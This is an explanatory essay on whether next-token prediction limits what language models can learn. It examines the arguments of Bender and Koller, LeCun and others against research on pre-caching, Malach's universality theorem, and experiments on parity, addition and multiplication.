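# Claims that next-token predictors could never acquire certain abilities, and how they turned out

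## Next-token prediction and the claims made about it

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and writes more of it. In the first stage of training, its only task is next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to every piece of text that could follow a given passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT began this way, as did the systems that now write software and solve research problems in mathematics. Various critics have long argued that because the task is so simple, such a model could never do arithmetic, write new code, hold an internal picture of the world, keep track of what other people believe, or plan. Some meant every possible system of this kind and others meant only the model they had just tried, so judging who was right depends on which claim they were making.

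### How the models learn

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Tokenizers split text based more on how often strings of characters occur than on what they mean. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 receives as "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3 receives the number 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41".

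In training, the network processes existing text and at each position outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training loss is the sum of −log p over all positions, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in "The cat is on the mat", the network predicts each word from the words before it and gives "on" a probability of 0.5, "the" 0.8 and "mat" 0.1 in the last three positions. With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss over these positions is 3.22. Most of the loss comes from "mat", so raising its probability can reduce the loss most. If an adjustment to the network's parameters raises it to 0.4, the last term falls to 0.92 and the loss to 1.83.

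Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the first loss, 3.22, is also −log of 0.04, the probability the network assigned to the whole three-token continuation (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1). A low loss therefore means that the network assigns a high probability to entire passages, even though it predicts one token at a time.

During training, the network always predicts from the correct earlier tokens, even where its own guess would have been wrong. This is called teacher forcing. In use, the model has no correct text to predict from, so it picks a token from its own distribution, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. This is called autoregressive generation. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) object that critics conflate the two procedures, although each can fail without the other.

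A model that has had only this training is called a base model. It continues text fluently, but nothing in the loss favours true or helpful continuations over merely likely ones. Developers therefore train it further, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model writes a whole response, something grades it, and the training makes highly graded responses more likely. For the first chatbots, people ranked responses, and a second model learned to imitate their rankings and grade responses itself. Reasoning models appeared around 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes them as specially trained cousins of ordinary language models. Their developers use reinforcement learning heavily, often on problems with checkable answers, and the models learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

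A reasoning model still produces one token at a time, but it no longer learns only by predicting the next token of text that somebody else wrote. The blog post *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) treats this as the biggest objection to the label "next-token prediction", because the first stage of training alone yields "relatively weak models". How much of the later ability came from the later training is a separate question.

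### From "only predicts" to "never"

Some people argue that a model can never do X because it is trained only to predict the next token. The conclusion follows only with a second premise, that no system trained this way can do X, which people often leave unstated. Millière and Buckner call this omission the "Redescription Fallacy". They compare it to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. They accept that the argument becomes valid if someone supplies evidence that such a system is inherently incapable of X.

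Someone can accept that language models are "just" next-token predictors without accepting that this limits what they can learn to do. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan as a clear proponent of the "just" next-token predictor view. Yet in the quoted passage, Shanahan says that next-token prediction "is sufficient for solving previously unseen reasoning problems".

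Grzankowski and colleagues also reject the description, on two grounds. First, they argue that further training chatbots to answer questions changes the model's function, just as Play-Doh, originally a wallpaper cleaner, became a toy when its makers began to rework it for children. This seems right, but it is an argument about what to call a chatbot. It does not apply to base models, and renaming a model does not give it new abilities. Their second argument is more useful here. If one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice, both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why only one can tell you how to whisk an egg. The explanation lies in what each model learned. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in his essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*: the objective shaped the model, but it does not describe what the model now does.

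The output format doesn't exclude anything either. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any sequence r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on equals P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × P(r₃ | r₁, r₂) and so on. So for any process that produces text, some next-token predictor produces text with exactly the same probabilities. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the most tempting defence of next-token prediction, but they are careful not to overstate what it proves. It guarantees that a suitable predictor exists, but not that training on a finite amount of text will find it or that a network of fixed size could compute it. A sound argument for a limit has to show that something prevents a suitable predictor from being learned or computed, and critics have proposed five such obstacles.

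### Five forms of the argument

#### The information is not in text

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that training on linguistic form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to convey. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers and learns to predict one speaker's replies from patterns alone. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when the other speaker is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't help because it doesn't know what a stick is.

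Researchers disagree about how much this rules out. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts the core argument under this definition of meaning but observes that it has no implications for tasks that take place wholly in text. A translation program might use a rich internal model of the world and still have no "meaning", so long as it had built that model from text. That is a fair reading of the core argument, but Bender and Koller also made a prediction about behaviour when they wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They conceded that a learner equipped to recognise unit tests in computer code (short checks that pair a program's inputs with its expected outputs) would have partial access to what the code means. This concession may apply beyond code, because text from the web is also full of worked sums and answer keys.

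Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a quantitative version of the argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He put a model's training text at about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person some 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 20 megabytes a second, so it has carried about 10¹⁵ bytes, fifty times as much as the text. When asked whether a system could build a model of the world by predicting words, LeCun answered "Most probably no", because "there's just not enough information there". Fridman objected that language is already compressed, and that a trillion jokes about dropped mugs would together reveal how gravity works. LeCun replied that people do not bother to write down what everyone knows. Bytes are a poor measure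 here, since most of what reaches the eye is redundant. To support the argument, LeCun needs to identify particular facts that text omits, and he has offered some, such as that an object on a table moves when the table does.

#### The objective gives no reason to learn the ability

Even if the information is there, the loss rewards only predicting the right next token, and a model might do that by simpler means than understanding. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the common worry that good performance comes from memorised "surface statistics", a long list of correlations with no model of the process that produced the text.

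Outputs alone can hardly decide this, since a long enough list would produce the same outputs. Researchers therefore train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a given fact from the network's internal activations, and then change those activations to see whether the predictions change to match. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald and colleagues stated the objection cautiously, writing that the objective lets a model master "formal but not necessarily functional linguistic competence". This means that a model can learn grammar without necessarily learning to use language to reason or get things done, though it could learn both.

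#### Too little computation per token

In the same interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said that reasoning in language models is primitive because the network spends the same amount of computation on every token. An easy question and an undecidable one receive the same amount of computation if their answers are equally long, whereas people spend longer on harder problems.

The premise is true of standard models, but it also means that total computation is proportional to the number of tokens in the answer, as LeCun also noted. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of working runs its network about a hundred times as often as one that replies in ten, and it can read its earlier steps as it goes. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical results that models of the usual design can express more when they generate a chain of thought. This form of the argument is therefore much stronger for immediate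 answers than for answers with room for working.

#### Errors compound

If each token has a small chance ε of being wrong, and errors are independent, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − ε)^L. If ε is 0.01 and L is 200, that is about 13%. LeCun also made this argument to Fridman, calling independence "a very strong assumption". The formula also assumes that mistakes are never corrected, so it doesn't apply to a model that notices a mistake and goes back to fix it.

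#### The objective skews which tasks are easy

In the fifth form of the claim, a model that learned by assigning probabilities to text should do better when the task or the right answer is common in its training data than when it is rare, even if both cases require the same steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute an argument of this kind to McCoy and colleagues, who published it in 2023. Because the claim does not rule out any ability, success on a task does not refute it, but a pattern of errors unrelated to frequency would.

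### How to score a claim

Scoring a claim requires a record of who made it, when, in what words and about which systems. Which systems it covers decides most cases. In an appendix, Bender and Koller say that a simple sum is beyond GPT-2, a model from 2019, and also beyond "any pure LM". Later systems cannot falsify the report about GPT-2, but the claim about any pure LM is an impossibility claim, and a single pure language model that can add would refute it. LeCun's remarks on the Lex Fridman Podcast also vary in scope. He said that language models "certainly can't plan", which taken alone is a report about the present, and that they do not understand intuitive physics, "at least not at the moment". But he also said yes when Fridman asked whether the fixed computation per token was a fundamental flaw of these models.

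Treating a report that a model failed as a claim that models could never succeed would be unfair to the critics, because it would mark them wrong for accurately describing the models they had tested. It would also mislead readers about the models. In 2017, Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the passages of a reading test to trip up the systems of the day. The best of those systems scored 39 and 50 out of 100 on the two altered sets. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 and 77, but Bowman shows that later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also randomly sampled ten analysis papers on pretrained models from one 2021 conference, and none examined a model released after summer 2019.

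Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was built to trick it or a model like it. The last condition matters because anyone can assemble a test on which a given model scores zero, as long as the model makes some mistakes. Bowman limits this rule to failures because developers try to carry successes over from one generation of models to the next, but nobody tries to preserve the failures.

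Successes also need checking, because a model may simply recall an answer if the test question and its answer were in the training text. Researchers call this overlap data contamination. Problems that weren't in the training text are better evidence, and so are experiments on a model's internals.

Each impossibility claim then gets one of four verdicts.

- Overturned on its own terms: a system of the kind that the claim named has done what the claim ruled out.
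- Overturned only for models with further training or tools: the ability has appeared in, say, a reasoning model or a model that can run code, but nobody has shown it in the kind of system that the claim named.
- Standing: no system within the claim's scope has done it, or the claim is a formal result that holds under its stated assumptions. A claim can stand today and fall next year.
- Too vague to test: the author's words do not settle what would count as a counterexample.

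A reasoning model's success can count against one claim without affecting another. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only on string prediction, so what a reasoning model does after months of reinforcement learning doesn't test their claim. LeCun's claim does cover reasoning models, because Fridman had asked him about models like GPT-4, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and LeCun attributed their limits to producing one token after another. He expected systems that plan to arrive within a few years, but on a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models. Reasoning models are still autoregressive, so any planning they do is evidence against his claim.

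## How training on the next token can teach more than the next token needs

The loss rewards a model only for predicting the next token, and critics infer that the model has no reason to learn more than surface correlations. This inference holds only if surface correlations are enough to predict text about as well as possible. Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that they are far from enough, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

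### Predictors and imitators

Yudkowsky imagines a list, probably somewhere on the web, in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. The writer of the list might pick 89 and 97, multiply them and put the product, 8,633, first. A model reads from left to right, so it has to predict the primes from 8,633, which it can do reliably only by factoring. Suppose the list uses only the 21 two-digit primes and each is a single token. A model that has learned only that a two-digit prime comes next gives each one a probability of 1/21, for a loss of ln 21, or about 3.04, on the first prime. A model that can factor still can't tell which of the two primes the writer put first, so it gives each a probability of 1/2, for a loss of about 0.69. Training therefore rewards factoring, even though the writer only had to multiply. Yudkowsky conceded that GPT models would not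 manage this with large primes.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a more everyday example, in which doctors write up patients with a new disease they do not understand. One patient, a bat farmer, comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. A model can predict "fever" to some extent because coughs and fevers often appear together in text. To predict the whole course of the illness, it would need something closer to a theory of the disease.

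An imitator only has to produce text that could pass for a person's, whereas a predictor has to give a high probability to what a particular person wrote, including the mistakes. A predictor can foresee those mistakes without being equally prone to them. Yudkowsky is therefore right that the loss can reward abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the training text, but a model may not develop every ability the loss rewards.

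In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026), Scott Alexander argues that researchers can learn what a trained network computes only by examining it, even if they know it was trained to predict the next token. He compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to sensory prediction. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, and gave them brains that learn largely by predicting what the senses will report next. Yet someone adding two numbers thinks about carrying the one, not about reproduction or the next sensation. When a team at Anthropic examined how its model Claude predicts line breaks, they found that it represents quantities, such as the number of characters so far, as positions on curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves.

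As Alexander points out, nobody would have guessed that mechanism from the phrase "next-token predictor". But a line break is itself a token, so the example isn't evidence that models learn more than predicting the next token requires. The argument also doesn't establish which abilities training will produce.

### Rewarded but not learned

In the replies to Yudkowsky's post, Jan Kulveit agreed that human ability is not the upper limit for text prediction, but objected that what a loss function would reward "in principle tells you very little about what the system will do". People would gain a lot by predicting lottery numbers, but they do not learn to. Paul Christiano described a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program that trains on this game and wins a third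 of the time has not learned to do that.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes models that failed to learn a computation that would have lowered their training loss. The models receive a string of 50 random values, each +1 or −1, and must output the product, which is +1 if the number of −1s is even. Computer scientists call this the parity problem. In most of the training sequences, the answer comes immediately after the input. Even a shallow transformer (the standard design for language models) has the capacity to compute it in one step, which would lower the loss by ln 2, or 0.69, on each of those sequences. But after 50,000 updates on 256 fresh sequences each, nearly 13 million in all, the models were still guessing whenever they answered immediately. With only 11 or 12 values, they eventually learned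 the task.

Parity is hard to learn this way because training has no small improvements to build on. Someone who knows 49 of the 50 values still has an even chance of getting the product wrong. In the doctors' case histories, by contrast, each fact about the disease helps a little. So the fact that an ability would lower the loss is weak evidence that a model will acquire it, unless smaller gains lead up to it.

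### Three sources of the training signal

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) took the critics' worry literally and asked why transformers learn features that are useless for predicting a given token. They call a feature useless in this sense if some optimal predictor of that token doesn't use it.

A transformer computes a series of activations at each position in the text, layer by layer, using the same weights at every position. A mechanism called attention lets each position read the activations of earlier ones. Training calculates the gradient, which describes how the total loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Since the total loss is a sum over all positions, training to improve a prediction late in the text can change how the network processes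 a word near the beginning.

To separate these effects, Rofin and colleagues pick out the activations at one position i and one layer. Let L_j be the loss on the prediction made at position j, and let L_j* be the same loss when the chosen activations count as fixed numbers, so that no training signal passes through them. The whole gradient, ∇L, then splits into three parts:

- Direct learning is ∇L_i − ∇L_i*. This signal comes from the prediction made at position i and passes through the chosen activations.
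- Pre-caching is the sum of ∇L_j − ∇L_j* over all other positions j. It also passes through the chosen activations, but it comes from later predictions that read them. Earlier positions contribute nothing, because they cannot read position i.
- Circuit sharing is the sum of ∇L_j* over all positions. None of this signal passes through the chosen activations, but it still affects them, because a change to the weights for the sake of one position changes what every position computes.

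When the parts are added, the starred terms cancel and leave the full gradient. The decomposition is therefore an identity that holds for any transformer, and experiments are needed to measure how much pre-caching and circuit sharing contribute.

Rofin and colleagues blocked pre-caching with myopic training, a method from *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024), which also coined the term pre-caching. In myopic training, later positions can still use earlier activations, but the losses at later positions send no training signal back through those activations. Rofin and colleagues blocked circuit sharing by giving the early positions one set of weights and the later positions another.

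### The Conditioned Majority task

Their most telling experiment uses a vocabulary of three tokens, here called A, B and C. Each sequence opens with ten random tokens. The next ten come from whichever token followed A most often in the opening, with ties allowed. In the opening A B C A B B A C A B, for example, B follows A three times and C once, so the rest of the sequence is all Bs.

A transformer with two layers can solve this. In the first layer, each position checks whether the token before it was A. In the second, the model looks back at the positions that passed the check and counts which tokens appear there. But during the opening, this check doesn't improve the next prediction, because the next token is random and no predictor can do better than giving each candidate a probability of 1/3. Direct learning therefore doesn't train the model to make the check during the opening, even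 though later predictions depend on the result.

For comparison, Rofin and colleagues used a simpler task, Majority, in which the second half repeats the most frequent token of the first. One layer of attention is enough for this task. The table gives the accuracy on the first token after the opening, averaged over ten training runs.

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
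| Circuit sharing blocked | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pre-caching blocked | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Both blocked | 0.96 | 0.76 |

When pre-caching was blocked, the models never learned the two-layer solution to Conditioned Majority. They still did much better than chance, perhaps because a token that is common overall is also likely to be common after A, and a single layer can count overall frequency. Blocking circuit sharing did not reduce accuracy. In the models with separate weights, pre-caching clearly accounted for the check on the preceding token. In the ordinary models, however, the signal came from mixed sources, and Rofin and colleagues suspect that those models relied partly on a shortcut.

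Wu and colleagues had already found a similar effect with numbers in place of tokens. Their models sometimes had to output a sum of sines of the previous ten inputs, which is much easier if each position computes the sine of its own input in advance. When one output in ten required the sum, ordinary training reached an error of 0.016, while myopic training reached only 0.97. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26. Even when only one output in a hundred required the sum, and most of the sines were never used, the ordinary models still computed them in advance.

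These experiments refute the claim that next-token training can teach only what helps with the next token, but how much pre-caching matters for ordinary language is less clear. Rofin and colleagues trained small models on simple children's stories and found an average loss of 3.29 with pre-caching blocked and 2.53 without the block. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities for the correct token of about 4% and 8%, respectively. Parts of speech and grammatical relations were about equally easy to decode from the activations of both kinds of model, so simple syntax seems to need only direct learning. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked a passage's position in the story.

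Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found little pre-caching in a language model the size of GPT-2. Later positions mostly used information that earlier positions had needed for their own predictions, which Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs. Pre-caching increased with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. The two results are hard to reconcile, since the models trained on children's stories were even smaller than GPT-2. Differences in the texts and the length of training may explain the discrepancy.

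Rofin and colleagues switched off more than 14,000 features one at a time in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and compared each feature's effect on the next token with its effect on later tokens. The features with the most delayed effects mostly concerned computer code, such as the definitions of classes and methods, but so did many of the features with the most immediate effects. Pre-caching is also distinct from looking ahead to particular words, and the features with delayed effects contributed less to such lookahead than the others did. The same decomposition helps explain why a model trained on the board game Othello keeps track of squares that don't affect the next legal move.

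In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers on data from processes with hidden states. They found that the activations encoded a probability for each hidden state, given the tokens so far. Two sets of these probabilities can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later tokens, and the activations held information about the whole future of the sequence.

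### Malach's theorem and the data it assumes

A model may also learn a difficult ability because people write out the steps in its training text. Christiano suggested testing for this by having a model forecast how a news story will turn out in two ways. In the first, the model predicts the outcome directly. In the second, it predicts what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from reproducing steps that people write down.

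Malach (2023) proved in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that, for any function a computer can compute efficiently, there is a dataset of written steps from which a next-token predictor can learn to approximate the function well. This is true even of linear predictors, which choose each token by taking a weighted sum of the tokens so far.

On its own, a weighted sum is very limited. It cannot even tell whether exactly one of two bits, x and y, is 1. But a linear predictor can do this if it writes down two intermediate tokens:

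- a = 1 if x + y ≥ 1, and otherwise 0
- b = 1 if x + y ≥ 2, and otherwise 0
- answer = 1 if a − b ≥ 1, and otherwise 0

If both bits are 1, then a and b are both 1 and the answer is 0. If only one is 1, then a is 1, b is 0 and the answer is 1. Each line is a weighted sum compared with a threshold, and the last line works because the predictor's earlier output is part of its input.

The general proof uses the same idea. Any efficient computation can be broken into threshold steps like these, and the number of steps grows only polynomially with the running time. Malach's training strings record the result of every step as a token, so each step is a simple prediction that standard methods can learn from examples. If the chance of a mistake anywhere in the string is at most ε when the model reads correct text, it is also at most ε when the model reads its own output, because a run without mistakes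 is identical to the correct text.

This refutes any claim that next-token prediction in itself rules out an efficiently computable ability, but the theorem guarantees only that a suitable dataset exists. Malach builds that dataset by running a program that already computes the function and writing out its intermediate results, and acknowledges that obtaining such strings "might be costly, or even impossible". Web text isn't guaranteed to include the intermediate steps. For example, a list of products and their prime factors leaves out the factoring, and a published proof usually leaves out the failed attempts that led to it. Omitting steps can also make learning much harder. For parity, Malach shows that cutting the number of intermediate tokens by a factor of k makes the computation needed for learning grow exponentially with k, at least for a broad family of methods that includes variants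 of gradient descent.

Real text sometimes includes the steps that lead to an answer, and Tsilivis and colleagues tested how models learn from such a mixture. In a fraction p of their parity sequences, the complete input was followed by the running products in order, ending with the answer. In the rest, it was followed by the answer alone. With p at 0.75, the models quickly learned to write out the steps and get the answer right. With p at 0.25, a model that always chose its most likely token did no better than chance.

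The reason is that the first running product is just the first input value, and a short answer equals that value half the time. Out of 100 sequences, 25 begin with that token and continue, while about 37 begin with it and stop. Stopping is more likely, so a model that picks the most likely token stops there, and its answer is a guess. Continuing becomes more likely only when p, the share of sequences that include the steps, is greater than (1 − p)/2, or one third. The models had nevertheless learned the method. When they sampled tokens according to their probabilities, they wrote out the steps a quarter of the time and got those answers right, for an overall accuracy of 62.5%. A short period of reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100%.

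*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) makes a similar point about knowledge. Suppose a base model had worked out how to align AI with human aims. Given "The solution to alignment is:", it would probably still continue with what people usually write, because it would also have learned that nobody has published a solution. The essay adds that better prediction could make a model's answers less accurate, once further gains come from modelling people's errors more closely. A wrong answer from a base model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability, unless someone has also tried other prompts, taken repeated samples or examined the activations.

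## Arithmetic

Bender and Koller made the boldest claim about arithmetic in an appendix to their 2020 paper. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", collected five continuations, and concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". They reasoned that arithmetic questions require a reader to connect language to an external world, in this case the world of numbers. Anyone with a language model can check this prediction, unlike their thought experiment about the octopus and the bear.

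### GPT-3's results

GPT-3 came out in May of the same year. It was trained only to predict the next token, so it was a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports its accuracy on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. The questions took the form "What is 48 plus 76?", and only the exact answer counted. The table shows its accuracy with several solved examples in the prompt and with none. The scores without examples are taken from *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), which reproduces them.

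| Problem | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0% | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| Four-digit subtraction | 7.5% | 26.8% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 29.2% |
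| Two operations on single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5) | 9.8% | 21.3% |

To check whether GPT-3 had seen the answers in training, its developers searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in their test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus". They found 17, while GPT-3 had answered about 1,600 correctly. The search would have missed sums laid out differently, such as in a table, but the wrong answers also suggest calculation. GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, a mistake people make when adding, not when looking up an answer.

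Bender and Koller's claim was therefore already false when they published it. They had predicted that a pure language model would fail at the sum, and GPT-3 did not, though one could still argue that it didn't know what a number is. The evidence from later base models is even stronger. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four of them on simple addition and subtraction, without any further training, and all four scored between 98.5% and 100%.

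The result depended heavily on model size, and the failures of the second-largest version of GPT-3 did not predict what the largest could do. The smaller model, with 13 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, solved two-digit sums only about half the time and scored below 10% on everything harder.

### Why long sums are hard from left to right

GPT-3's scores fall steeply as the numbers get longer, partly because of the order in which it writes digits. People add from the right, but a language model normally writes the leftmost digit first, which means it has to work out every carry before it writes anything. For example, 457 + 542 = 999 but 458 + 542 = 1000, so the last digit of the first number determines whether the answer starts with 9 or 1.

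*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that language models use a shortcut for addition, working out each digit by looking only one column to the right. With two numbers this usually works, because a column total of 10 or more always produces a carry and a total of 8 or less never does. A total of 9 is ambiguous, because it produces a carry only if it receives one from further right. With random digits, this total occurs in one column out of ten, so a sum of two 20-digit numbers has about an 86% chance of containing at least one column that the shortcut can't resolve. With four numbers, the incoming carry can be as large as 3, so any column total ending in 7, 8 or 9 is ambiguous and the shortcut fails three times as often.

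Writing the answer backwards largely removes the difficulty, because each digit then depends only on one digit from each number and the carry the model has just worked out. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) compared layouts by fine-tuning GPT-3 on 1,000 addition problems in each. The largest model reached 34% accuracy with the ordinary layout, 80.9% with the answer reversed, and 99.5% when it wrote out detailed steps. Reversing the digits made subtraction worse. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* reports that written steps also helped without further training. When the numbers had commas between their digits, GPT-3 failed completely with examples that gave only the answers, but examples that included the working helped it add them.

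### The limit on computation per token

The other possible explanation, LeCun's, is that a model uses the same amount of computation for every token. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of the layers below it. It can do many operations in parallel, but its number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before writing a token, however long the problem is. Theorists such as Merrill and Sabharwal study this limit by comparing transformers to constant-depth circuits, whose number of layers doesn't grow with the input.

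A network can add without a long chain of steps because it can work out the carry into every column at once. The carry into a column depends on the nearest column to its right whose digits do not add up to 9. If those digits add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and otherwise there is none. In 458 + 542, the column totals are 9, 9 and 10, so the 10 causes a carry into every column to its left. In 457 + 542, every column totals 9, so there are no carries. Constant-depth circuits can also multiply if their gates can count how many of their inputs are on, so the known limits do not rule out multiplication either.

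Nested calculations are a better test of the limit, because each operation depends on the result of the one inside it. GPT-3 did far worse on problems like 9 × (7 + 5) than on adding two-digit numbers. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) made models answer immediately, with no written steps. Qwen3.5-397B, a much newer open model from Alibaba, multiplied two four-digit numbers correctly 90.6% of the time but solved almost none of the problems with five to seven nested operations.

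The number of reasoning steps a model can do without writing them out is growing. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could answer questions that chain together four or five facts without writing anything first, while GPT-5.6 Sol could chain two or three. The questions didn't involve arithmetic, but as in a multi-step calculation, each step depends on the result of the one before.

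Writing out intermediate steps lifts the limit, as it did for Malach's linear predictor, because the model can start each new step from results it has already written. Baherwani and colleagues credit Merrill and Sabharwal with the theoretical result for transformers, and note that the benefit is greatest on serial problems such as these nested calculations.

### Multiplication and the failure to generalise

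Critics had a stronger case with multiplication than with addition. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers approached five digits.

To test whether the models had seen too little multiplication, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, ranging from one digit by one digit to four digits by two. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. They then trained it on the full working of long multiplication, for problems of up to three digits by two, and got the same result. They also kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, making 60 passes through the data that had no written steps, at a cost of $50,000, and saw no improvement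 on larger problems.

GPT-3 usually got single steps of its written working right, but errors in early steps spread to later ones. The training set with written steps had no problems that multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit ones. When GPT-3 answered such problems correctly, 82.3% of the answers followed working that contained a mistake. Dziri and colleagues suspect that it had memorised many of these products. It could also get parts of an answer right by shortcuts. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

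"Faith and Fate" concluded that transformers solve problems such as multi-digit multiplication by matching pieces of the calculation to pieces seen in training. It argued that because models write one token after another, the difficulty "cannot be resolved by instructing the model" to work step by step. This is an impossibility claim, though elsewhere the paper said more cautiously that transformers "could be inherently limited", and it acknowledged that budget had limited the amount of training. The experiments show that GPT-3, after training on short problems, had not learned a rule it could apply to longer ones, but they don't show that no model could learn one.

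### Why direct training fails, and one way round it

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues compared a network that failed at multiplication with one of the same design that succeeded. Both had only two layers and learned from the same 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. The digits were written starting with the ones place, so the models didn't have to anticipate carries.

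The first network, trained on questions and answers alone, got about 81% of individual digits right but fewer than 1% of whole answers. A network with 12 layers did no better. The other network's training examples initially included the written working between question and answer. After each pass through the data, Bai and colleagues deleted another eight tokens of working, until only the question and answer remained. The network then answered all 1,000 test problems correctly without writing any steps.

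The product 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965 illustrates where direct training got stuck. The last digit needs only 1 × 5. The fourth digit from the right needs four small products, 1 × 5, 3 × 0, 3 × 1 and 8 × 5, which add up to 48. A carry of 1, which depends on six other small products, makes 49, so the digit is 9 and 4 carries over. The directly trained network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest, and eventually the third-lowest. It never learned the four in between, even after they became the only source of error.

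In the successful network, the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text. The second layer retrieved the pairs it needed for each digit of the answer. This is a form of pre-caching, and in this comparison it arose only in the network that had the written steps to start from.

Bai and colleagues checked their explanation by adding a second training objective, which required the network to predict the running total behind each digit. A two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing the working. The network was therefore capable of multiplying four-digit numbers, but didn't learn to do so from ordinary training on questions and answers, much as the parity models in the previous section failed to learn a computation they could perform. The gradual removal method also still uses next-token prediction, applied to a changing set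 of texts, so the failure came from the combination of objective and data rather than the objective alone.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that multiplication requires a network to combine distant digits. In the primary-school method, each step involves only two digits and a carry, which are close together on the page. The paper therefore attributes the difficulty to the usual practice of writing the problem in a single line, and describes a 321-parameter network that, given a better layout, multiplies exactly at lengths far beyond those it trained on. This doesn't really conflict with the findings of Bai and colleagues, whose networks had to work with text in a line, as language models do unless they write out the steps.

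### What networks compute when they add

A correct sum doesn't show how a model arrived at it. In LLaMA 3, a number such as 147 is a single token, so nothing in the input separates its digits, but *Modular Arithmetic* found distinct pathways inside the network for different digit positions. It examined only base models, so these pathways came from next-token prediction alone.

A circle can be used to find the last digit of a sum. If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced evenly around it, they sit 36 degrees apart. Adding 6 and 9 then means turning 216 degrees and another 324, for a total of 540. That is one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. Bai and colleagues report that Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that language models use this kind of trigonometry to add. A circle alone loses the carry, but a helix, which moves forward as it winds, can represent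 a number's size as well as its last digit.

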